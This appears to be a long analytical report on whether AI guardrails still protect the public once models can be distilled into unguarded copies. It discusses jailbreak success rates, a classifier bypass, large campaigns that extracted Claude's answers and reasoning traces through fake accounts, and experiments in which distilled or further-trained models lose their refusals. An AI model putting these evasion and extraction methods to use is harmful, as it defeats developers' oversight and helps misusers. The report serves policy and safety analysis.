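# Whether guardrails on AI models still protect the public when the models can be copied by distillation

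## Guardrails, distillation and the two arguments

An AI model that can find a flaw in a web browser and write the code to exploit it helps the people who maintain the browser, but it would help a thief just as much. A model that knows virology well raises the same problem. Developers of the most capable models therefore limit what the public can do with them by adding guardrails. A guardrail is any measure, whether trained into a deployed model or built around it, that keeps people from using the model for serious harm.

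Distillation can let people who want to do harm get around guardrails without any ingenuity of their own. A competitor can ask a guarded model a great many questions, record the answers, and train its own model on them. If the competitor then publishes that model without guardrails, people who want to do harm can use the copy instead of the original. Some people conclude that guardrails on the original are pointless. Others think that guardrails still delay misuse and keep the most dangerous abilities out of the copy, and that an unguarded copy is harder to use than a public website. Much of the disagreement is about how large these effects are.

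### Where guardrails sit

A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Some guardrails are built into the weights. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests by giving it examples of such refusals. A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, either by removing texts on weapons from the training data or by training the knowledge away afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among the large developers in that industry body, warns that a little further training may bring the removed knowledge back.

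The other guardrails are system-level safeguards, which run outside the weights, on servers the developer controls. A classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests and answers as they pass and blocks those that look dangerous. Monitoring is slower. The developer searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse and bans the accounts behind them. Developers also use vetted access, giving a less restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

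Developers combine these measures because each of them sometimes fails. In tests that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarised, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. A trick that gets past safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Where a guardrail sits also affects whether a copied model will have it. A classifier is a program on the developer's servers, so collecting the model's answers doesn't copy it. Refusals are answers, so another model can learn them if they are in its training data.

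### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The two differ only in their safeguards. They have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with them.

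Fable 5's new classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building rival frontier models, and signs of distillation. When a classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. Flagged API requests are blocked with a stated reason, unless the developer has switched the fallback on. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involve a fallback and acknowledged that the classifiers also flag harmless requests. The cybersecurity check has two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic, and whatever it flags goes to a language model trained to judge whether to block the conversation.

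In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, the model started from known crashes in Firefox 147 and built a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts. The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, so a real attack would be harder. A member of the public who asks Fable 5 for this kind of help gets roughly what Opus 4.8 can do, because the classifiers flag nearly all such work. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a set of exercises in exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine, after 27 turns on average.

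People trying to evade the classifiers may do better. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks probably can't be ruled out. It says it aims to make them "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale, so it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days. According to Anthropic's product page for the current model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged requests still go to weaker models and security teams can still apply for Mythos.

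### Distillers, copies and misusers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes the usual method for language models, which is to collect prompts, record the teacher's answer to each, and train the student on the pairs.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum lists distillation as a possible guardrail, since a student might learn a teacher's medical skill without the knowledge needed for biological weapons. The dispute is about distillers, meaning companies or groups that train a student on someone else's model, usually against that model's terms of use. The resulting student is a copy in a loose sense, because it gets some of its abilities from the teacher but is rarely a full duplicate.

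A company that copies a model can keep the copy to itself or release it to everyone. People can use a closed model, such as Fable 5, only through an interface its developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 (Stout, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open weights with spreading power more widely and letting outsiders do safety research, but calls their risks fundamentally hard to manage because of the difficulty of maintaining external safeguards. For example, a developer cannot ensure that a classifier stays in place when other people run the model on their own machines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that malicious users can more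 easily remove the guardrails in open weights, and that no one can recall a model after its release.

The person who misuses a copy is usually not the distiller, and guardrails affect the two differently. A distiller wants a student model that is good at programming or mathematics, and most of its prompts are harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories of large-scale copying of Claude, gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks ordinary until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A model trained to refuse harmful requests would still answer it. The distiller's obstacles are classifiers that recognise the pattern, account bans, and rules against serving customers in its country.

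A misuser wants something specific and harmful, perhaps only once. Refusal training and cyber classifiers are meant to stop this person, but they don't help if the person uses a copy that lacks them. Sometimes the distiller is also the misuser. Anthropic worries that foreign laboratories will feed copied abilities into military and intelligence systems, and a state that does so does not need to wait for a copy to be released publicly.

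### The argument that copying defeats guardrails

Set out in steps, the case against guardrails runs as follows.

1. A distiller can copy a model's abilities from its answers alone.
2. The copy lacks the original's guardrails.
3. The copy reaches the public.
4. A misuser can use the copy about as easily as the original.
5. So guardrails on the original protect nobody.

Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both published versions of the early steps on 23 February 2026. Anthropic wrote that competitors can use distillation to acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them, and that the copies are "unlikely to retain" the original models' safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) described copies with strong coding abilities that had learned "little, if any, of the safety training" of their teacher models. Both were more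 tentative about public release. Anthropic said only that the risk multiplies if distillers open-source their models. Neither discussed how easily an ordinary person could misuse a copy.

There is a general reason to expect guardrails to get lost. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) writes the goal of distillation as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[d(S(x), T(x))\right] \le \varepsilon$$

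Here $T(x)$ is the teacher's answer to a prompt $x$, $S(x)$ is the student's, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\varepsilon$ is the gap the distiller will tolerate. The condition applies only on average over $\mathcal{D}$, the range of prompts in use. If $\mathcal{D}$ consists of programming exercises, a student can meet the condition without having been trained on a refusal. Whether real students refuse harmful requests has to be tested, since many start from a model that already has some refusal training.

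Anthropic and the Forum both conclude that the copying has to be stopped or at least made harder, not that guardrails are useless. Anthropic proposes better detection and joint action with other companies and governments, and the Forum proposes countermeasures that leave legitimate distillation alone. Their position is consistent, because losing a safeguard in the copy matters only if it did some good in the original. It also suits their commercial interests, because Anthropic loses money when a rival copies Claude, whether or not the guardrails survive, and so do the Forum's members when their models are copied. Their premises may well be true, but they need evidence from people with less at stake.

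Martin Roesch, head of cloud at the security company Vectra AI, comes closer to the harsh conclusion. In Security Point Break's *Anthropic Puts Mythos on a Leash*, he said of the Fable 5 launch that "Pandora's Box has been opened" and predicted that open-source models of similar effectiveness would be running on commodity hardware within six months. He doesn't mention distillation, but Fable 5's guardrails would lose just as much of their value if an open-weight developer reached Mythos 5's level through its own research. Stopping all copying would therefore preserve that value only to the extent that open-weight models catch up by copying.

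### The counter-argument

The defence of guardrails can take the same form.

1. An unguarded copy appears only some time after the original, and until then the misuser has to get past the guardrails.
2. Guardrails withhold dangerous answers from the distiller too, so the copy is weaker at dangerous tasks.
3. An unguarded copy costs the misuser hardware, money or skill that the original would not have demanded.
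4. So guardrails on the original prevent some misuse, even if nobody can prevent the copying.

The case against guardrails fails if any one of its premises is false, whereas delay, weaker copies or higher costs would each be enough to support the defence. But the defence shows only that guardrails prevent some misuse, which could mean a year of safety or a week. A guardrail that stops a handful of amateurs may not be worth the trouble it causes legitimate users.

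Guardrails could weaken a copy. If a distiller asks Fable 5 for exploits and the classifiers catch the requests, the distiller gets Opus 4.8's exploits instead and trains a student on those. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can obtain and partly on the computing power it has for training, so every banned account should also make the copy a little worse. But dangerous abilities may not come only from dangerous answers. Security Point Break cites Anthropic's finding that the improvements that made an earlier Mythos model better at fixing software flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A distiller who collects only harmless programming answers might still end up with a student that can attack software.

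The argument from delay and cost borrows from how developers already defend guardrails against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. It described a strategy of making universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce, keeping other jailbreaks narrow, and using monitoring to shut down any that get through. This reasoning only partly applies to copies. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody can do the same for an open-weight copy that thousands of people have already downloaded.

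Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, doubts that the danger is as great as either argument supposes. He objects that the alarm about an open-weight Mythos conflates too many unknowns, and recalls similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 that faded. Those precedents carry some weight, but Mythos can turn browser crashes into working exploits nearly nine times in ten, which neither earlier model could do.

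### What would decide between them

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes to score a jailbreak partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available. The Amazon bypass scored low on that measure because every other model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration exploit. The same baseline applies to guardrails, which can protect the public only from abilities that people cannot already get from a model without them.

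Researchers can measure how much ability passes through a teacher's answers by training the same student with and without them and comparing the results. The student's raw score proves little, since it may have been a good model to begin with. It is easier to measure whether a copy keeps any guardrails. Researchers can give the teacher and student the same harmful requests, count the refusals, and then test how much further training it takes to remove them.

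To test the claim that guardrails keep dangerous abilities out of a copy, researchers would need to compare students of a guarded teacher with students of the same teacher with its safeguards off, on tasks like the Firefox exploits. If the two groups do equally well, the classifiers have not kept any of those abilities out of the copies.

The claim about delay depends on the lag between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. This lag is best measured on dangerous tasks rather than general benchmarks. Evidence that the open-weight model is a copy would show whether distillation shortened the lag.

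Testing the claims about ease of use requires evidence about what people can do and what they choose to do. This evidence includes hardware prices, trials in which people of ordinary skill attempt a harmful task with an unguarded model, and case records showing which models criminals chose when they had access to both guarded and unguarded ones.

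## How a model's abilities are copied from its answers

The case against guardrails starts from the claim that a distiller can copy a model's abilities from its answers alone. A student model does learn from a teacher model's answers, for known mathematical reasons. It is much harder to measure how much it learns, or how much of a rival developer's progress came from the teacher model rather than the developer's own work. The companies and governments that make the strongest claims about this all have something to gain.

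### Training on probabilities and training on text

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes training small networks to behave like large ones that cost too much to run for the public. The small network, called the student, is trained on the probabilities that the large network, called the teacher, assigns to possible answers, because these hold more information than the teacher's final answers.

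A network that reads handwritten digits computes a score $z_i$ for each digit $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose an image of a 2 gets a score of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7", ignoring the other digits. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%, so a student trained on them would learn almost nothing about this 2 looking more like a 3 than a 7. At $T=5$ they are 68%, 21% and 11%, which show the resemblance clearly.

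For each training example, the developer runs teacher and student at the same high temperature and adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from where it should be. Write $p_i^{(T)}$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q_i^{(T)}$ for the student's, and $c$ for the correct digit. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\,T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)} \;-\; \alpha \log q_c^{(1)}$$

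The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The last term rewards the student for the correct answer, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results when they gave it a small weight $\alpha$. They multiplied the sum by $T^2$ because its effect on the student's weights shrinks as $1/T^2$ and would otherwise be too small at high temperatures.

This method worked very well on images of digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

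Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test set. It answered "3" too rarely overall, and after they corrected this by adjusting a single number, which they tuned on the test results, it recognised 98.6%. The student had learned enough about what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave for other digits.

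That result suggests that leaving a subject out of the training examples may not keep a student model from learning it. But the experiment depended on training the student on the teacher's probabilities. A distiller working through a public interface usually gets text, which here would be the answer "2" without the probability the teacher gave to 3.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and draws each from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. The outsider sees which token the teacher drew but not the distribution. So the outsider collects $N$ prompts $x$ with the teacher's answers $y$, and trains the student to find those answers likely:

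$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log q_\theta\!\left(y^{(n)}_t \,\middle|\, x^{(n)},\, y^{(n)}_{<t}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's answers. At each position, the student receives the prompt and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The position adds 0.11 to the loss if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Training shifts the weights to make the teacher's token more likely.

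The two losses are closer than they look. If the teacher draws its answers from a distribution $p$, the average text loss on a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\theta)$$

$H(p)$ is the randomness in the teacher's own answers, which the student can't change. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero only when they match. With unlimited answers, the outsider would therefore train towards the same target as someone who could read the probabilities directly, but with a limited number, the outsider has to estimate each distribution from a few samples. Hiding the probabilities makes copying less efficient, though the outsider can partly make up for that by collecting more answers.

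### Reasoning traces, cleaning and grading

Collecting finished answers is the simplest way to use a teacher model, but probably no longer the most valuable. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes others. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge amount of text, then refine it in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good solutions using the text loss above. In reinforcement learning, it attempts hard problems and gets a reward for solving them. A stronger model can supply material for every stage, including new practice problems.

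A model's written reasoning is especially useful for training a copy. Current models work through a hard problem in writing before they answer, and this record is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A trace shows the student model each step of the method, whereas a bare answer gives it only a few tokens to imitate. Many US developers hide the traces for this reason, and distillers work hard to get them anyway. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes a laboratory that sent over twelve thousand test requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the ones that succeeded. Anthropic also reported that the Chinese technology group Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the transcripts to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its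 Qwen models.

A teacher model can also clean training data by removing duplicates, errors and faulty reasoning steps. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, put 770,609 exchanges through a process over ten days in June 2026 in which Claude cleaned reasoning traces that Zhipu had earlier taken from Claude.

Grading works differently from all of this, because the student writes the answers. The teacher gives each one a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the student to raise its average score:

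$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

A student model that imitates its teacher can at most match it, but one that learns from the teacher's grades can arrive at solutions the teacher never wrote, provided the teacher can recognise them as good. CNAS points out that checking that 1 + 2 = 3 doesn't require a capable model, whereas judging whether a program still has all its features after translation into another programming language requires a very capable one. Anthropic had already reported in February that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek was using Claude as a grader.

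Distillers need prompts as well as answers, and some take the prompts from their own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, presented Claude's replies as coming from its own model, Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It accuses DeepSeek of something similar. The phone maker Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude, and SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. Requests like these cover what paying customers want a model to do, which prompts written by engineers might miss.

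### The documented campaigns

In February, Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, which targeted programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million targeted the same skills, along with data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek's 150,000 targeted reasoning, grading and rewriting politically sensitive questions to avoid Chinese censorship. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

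In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September Anthropic was reporting over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. The periods overlap, so the two figures should not be added.

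The US government made its own accusation that month in an advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The three agencies, which handle signals intelligence, cybersecurity and domestic security, allege that six named companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

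| Company | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Named by NSA, CISA and FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) | yes |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) | yes |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused, no count | yes |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) | yes |
| Zhipu / Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | yes |
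| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | no |
| SenseTime | – | accused, no count | no |
| StepFun | – | – | yes |

These counts include only the exchanges that Anthropic detected and attributed, and they don't show how many were used for training. Some exchanges had other purposes. Alibaba, for example, also had Claude help build its internal systems for developing models.

The agencies' dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. They write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve US models to train R1 and V3. But the twelve include Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out a month after the original R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of both its models during 2025, so the agencies may have combined several campaigns or given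 the wrong end date. Neither mistake would disprove the general accusation, but the list is a poor guide to what DeepSeek used to train the original R1, released in January 2025.

The list for Moonshot also needs careful reading because it includes both closed models, such as Claude Fable 5, and GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model.

Fable 5 is the most disputed entry. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios made the same charge in July. Randy Xia of Moonshot replied sarcastically that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so his company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But Fable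 5 first went on sale on 9 June and K3 appeared on 16 July, 37 days later. The US government suspended access to Fable for part of that time, and Xia may have been counting from its return. Even 37 days is far too short to build such a model from nothing, though it might be long enough to collect some answers and use them in a last round of fine-tuning.

Anthropic's September report gives only weak support to the charge that K3 learned from Fable. It says the campaigns since February targeted its Opus models, and that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. It mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos model, and Zhipu is the only company it describes trying to distil Fable. The agencies may know more than Anthropic does. CNAS notes that when a customer uses Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, the request goes to the provider,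 and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Still, the published evidence is much stronger for the claim that Moonshot distilled Opus.

### What the accused say, and what the accusers stand to gain

The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February allegations when TechInformed reported on them. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) says Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The expert in that article, Tian Feng, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused in September.

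China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said she had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

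Much of this defends distillation in general, which Anthropic and the US agencies also accept as legitimate. They object to fake accounts, stolen payment details and breaches of terms of use. A US company that trains on a Chinese open-weight model needs none of these, because the Chinese developer has published the weights. But the ministry is right that the technique is the same, and only the technique matters to whether guardrails survive, so a student model trained on legally purchased answers is just as likely to lack them.

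Anthropic gains from the accusations because they help it ask for government protection from cheaper competitors and support its position on export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic argued in February that the controls look ineffective only because people don't see how much of China's rapid progress depends on copying. Its own use of other people's work also exposes it to charges of hypocrisy. Fortune (2026) mentioned the accusations alongside the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

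But Anthropic also has some reason to play down how easily rivals can copy its product. Osmonbekov (2026), also in Fortune, connected the Alibaba dispute to the company's plans to sell shares to the public, because investors would want to know whether it could defend its lead.

Other accusers broadly agree with Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI made similar accusations against Chinese companies early in 2026. Google has documented a campaign without naming who ran it. Both companies share Anthropic's commercial interest, and the US government has a strategic one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from disinterested parties. Still, it would be odd for several competitors to invent the same kind of traffic. It seems well established that the campaigns happened, but not how much effect they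 had.

### How much text the distillers collected

The number of exchanges alone is a poor measure of how much text they contain, because an exchange might be one line or a hundred pages. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange on average.

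For comparison, CNAS uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even divided among the three companies, the copied text would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". An equal division would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times R1's set, so closer to one order of magnitude. The actual division was far from equal. At Lambert's rate, the companies' shares are as follows.

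| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens at Lambert's rate | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 |
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| DeepSeek, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 113–303 billion | 18–47 |

So by the February figures, DeepSeek, the best known of the three, obtained less text than it had used to fine-tune a single model a year earlier. Those figures gave little support to the claim that distillation explained DeepSeek's success. The July figure supports it more strongly. In two weeks DeepSeek ran about eighty times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, and on the same assumptions they would make a fine-tuning set many times larger than R1's.

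Lambert's range was an estimate for one set of campaigns, and nobody has shown that it fits another. A request forwarded from a customer may be short, and an exchange in which Claude grades an answer can give the distiller little more than a score. But if the range is roughly right for Alibaba, its 151 million exchanges contain between 1.4 and 3.8 trillion tokens, far more than anyone would need for fine-tuning of the kind DeepSeek did on R1. The amount of text no longer seems to limit the largest campaigns, but it is still unclear how much a student model learns from it.

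### How much ability distillation adds

Early attempts at copying had disappointing results. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the fine-tuned models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap in ability with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the collected answers covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure but got facts wrong.

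Distillers now have much more text. The low end of Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns is a thousand times the largest set in that study. They also have reasoning traces, which seem to matter more. For its 2025 R1 paper, DeepSeek trained two versions of an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one by large-scale reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and fine-tuned the other on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, many of them containing R1's reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 47% of the problems and the distilled version solved 72.6%.

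Those 800,000 examples are the fine-tuning set that Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. Training on R1's set improved a mid-sized model more than the model's own trial and error did. DeepSeek's February campaign collected an estimated 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, about a fifth to three-fifths of that amount, which might still have been useful if they were good reasoning traces.

Other, less detailed evidence also suggests that distillation improves a model's abilities. According to CNAS, Epoch AI tested publicly available distilled models and found that distillation meaningfully improved performance on specific benchmarks. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It published no figures with that statement, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gains were or how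 strong the student model was before distillation.

None of this shows how much distillation contributed to any particular Chinese model. CNAS thinks the contribution is large but explains why nobody can measure it. Measuring it would mean training the same student with and without the teacher's answers, which requires the developer's starting model, its private training data and the distilled text. Outside analysts have none of these. The experiment would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and its result might soon be out of date, since a teacher that grades short problems may be much more or less useful than one that grades very long ones.

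Comparing finished models doesn't establish how much of their ability was copied. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to US ones on programming and science tests than on tests of abstract reasoning, such as ARC-AGI. This could be because programming skill is easier to copy, or because Chinese companies put their limited computing power into the skills that customers pay for. Copying can also be indirect. Once one developer has distilled a US model such as Claude and published the result, others can distil that copy, so their models may owe something to Claude even if they never used fake accounts to access it.

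CNAS has no measurement of how much distillation helps, so it infers the benefit from the companies' behaviour. It argues that they are competent, well funded and in fierce competition, and that distilling at this scale would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't worthwhile. CNAS adds that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts", and that China has a relatively small industry for the expert-written training data that US developers buy. This is decent evidence that distillation is worth what it costs. But stolen credentials and shared subscriptions cost little, so even a modest improvement would justify the expense.

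The US agencies go further and conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. That doesn't follow, because scale shows effort, and a company can put great effort into a useful supplement. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a similar complaint from researchers about K3. They pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and some noted technical innovations in the model.

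Another reason to doubt the more dramatic claims is that a student model has to be good enough to learn from the teacher's answers. DeepSeek concluded from its own experiment that distillation is cheap and effective, but that progress beyond the current frontier may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Both require computing power and engineering skill that a collection of Claude's answers can't replace. A laboratory without them would get a modest imitation from the same 151 million exchanges, while one that already has a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning could use Claude's reasoning to catch up faster and Claude's grades to keep improving afterwards.

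## Whether the copy keeps the original's safety behaviour

A model trained on Claude's answers gains some of Claude's programming skill. The case against guardrails depends on the model gaining little or none of Claude's caution. It certainly doesn't gain the guardrails that run on Anthropic's servers, but it is less clear whether it learns to refuse requests as Claude does. At least one developer accused of distilling Claude sells a model that ranks close behind Claude in a test of refusals.

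Distillation does not copy system-level safeguards. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, classifiers, monitoring and account bans all require control over access to the model. A distiller who wants them has to build them again.

### Whether refusals pass from teacher to student

What a student model learns about refusing depends first on the prompts the distiller sends. If they are programming exercises, the teacher will rarely refuse, so the student will have almost no refusals to imitate. The distiller will probably discard any that do occur, because a refusal doesn't show how to write a program.

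A distiller who wants the copy to refuse harmful requests can train it to do so. *SafeSteer* (2026) made a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, then used it to train students from four different starting models. The students learned the teacher's safety behaviour without its habit of refusing harmless requests. A distiller of Claude does not control the teacher in this way, but could collect refusals by sending Claude harmful requests, at some risk of losing the accounts used.

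More worryingly, a student that starts out refusing harmful requests may stop doing so while it learns something harmless. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested this on Meditron-7B, an open medical model that they treated as if it were closed. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets and trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 25,000 of the answers, for about $12. They then gave all the models harmful medical requests, such as one for a fake prescription. The Llama model gave unsafe answers to 46% of the requests without the extra training and 86% with it, compared with 66% for Meditron.

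Meditron, the teacher, failed on two thirds of the requests itself, so it is more informative to compare the Llama models with and without the training. Training on harmless medical answers raised the rate of unsafe answers from 46% to 86%, well above the teacher's rate, which a faithful copy would have matched. The hand-written test set had only 50 requests, however, so the increase amounts to 20 more unsafe answers.

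A second experiment used teachers with stronger guardrails and shows more about the cause. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small models that already had refusal training and distilled a larger model from the same family into each, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. The students could learn from the teachers' full output probabilities, which outsiders normally can't see. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each small model without a teacher, on the reference answers supplied with the instructions.

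The table shows the share of harmful requests that each student answered on the test set, out of four, where that share rose most after distillation. On the other three sets, it rose by between 1.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

| Student model | Test set | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
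| Gemma 2, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

For Gemma and Qwen, fine-tuning without a teacher weakened refusals on these sets as much as distillation in the same format did. Further training on harmless material seems to have weakened them, whether or not a teacher wrote it. Only Llama's refusals weakened clearly more with a teacher. All three teachers had been trained to refuse, but even training the students on the teachers' full output probabilities for harmless text did not preserve the students' refusals.

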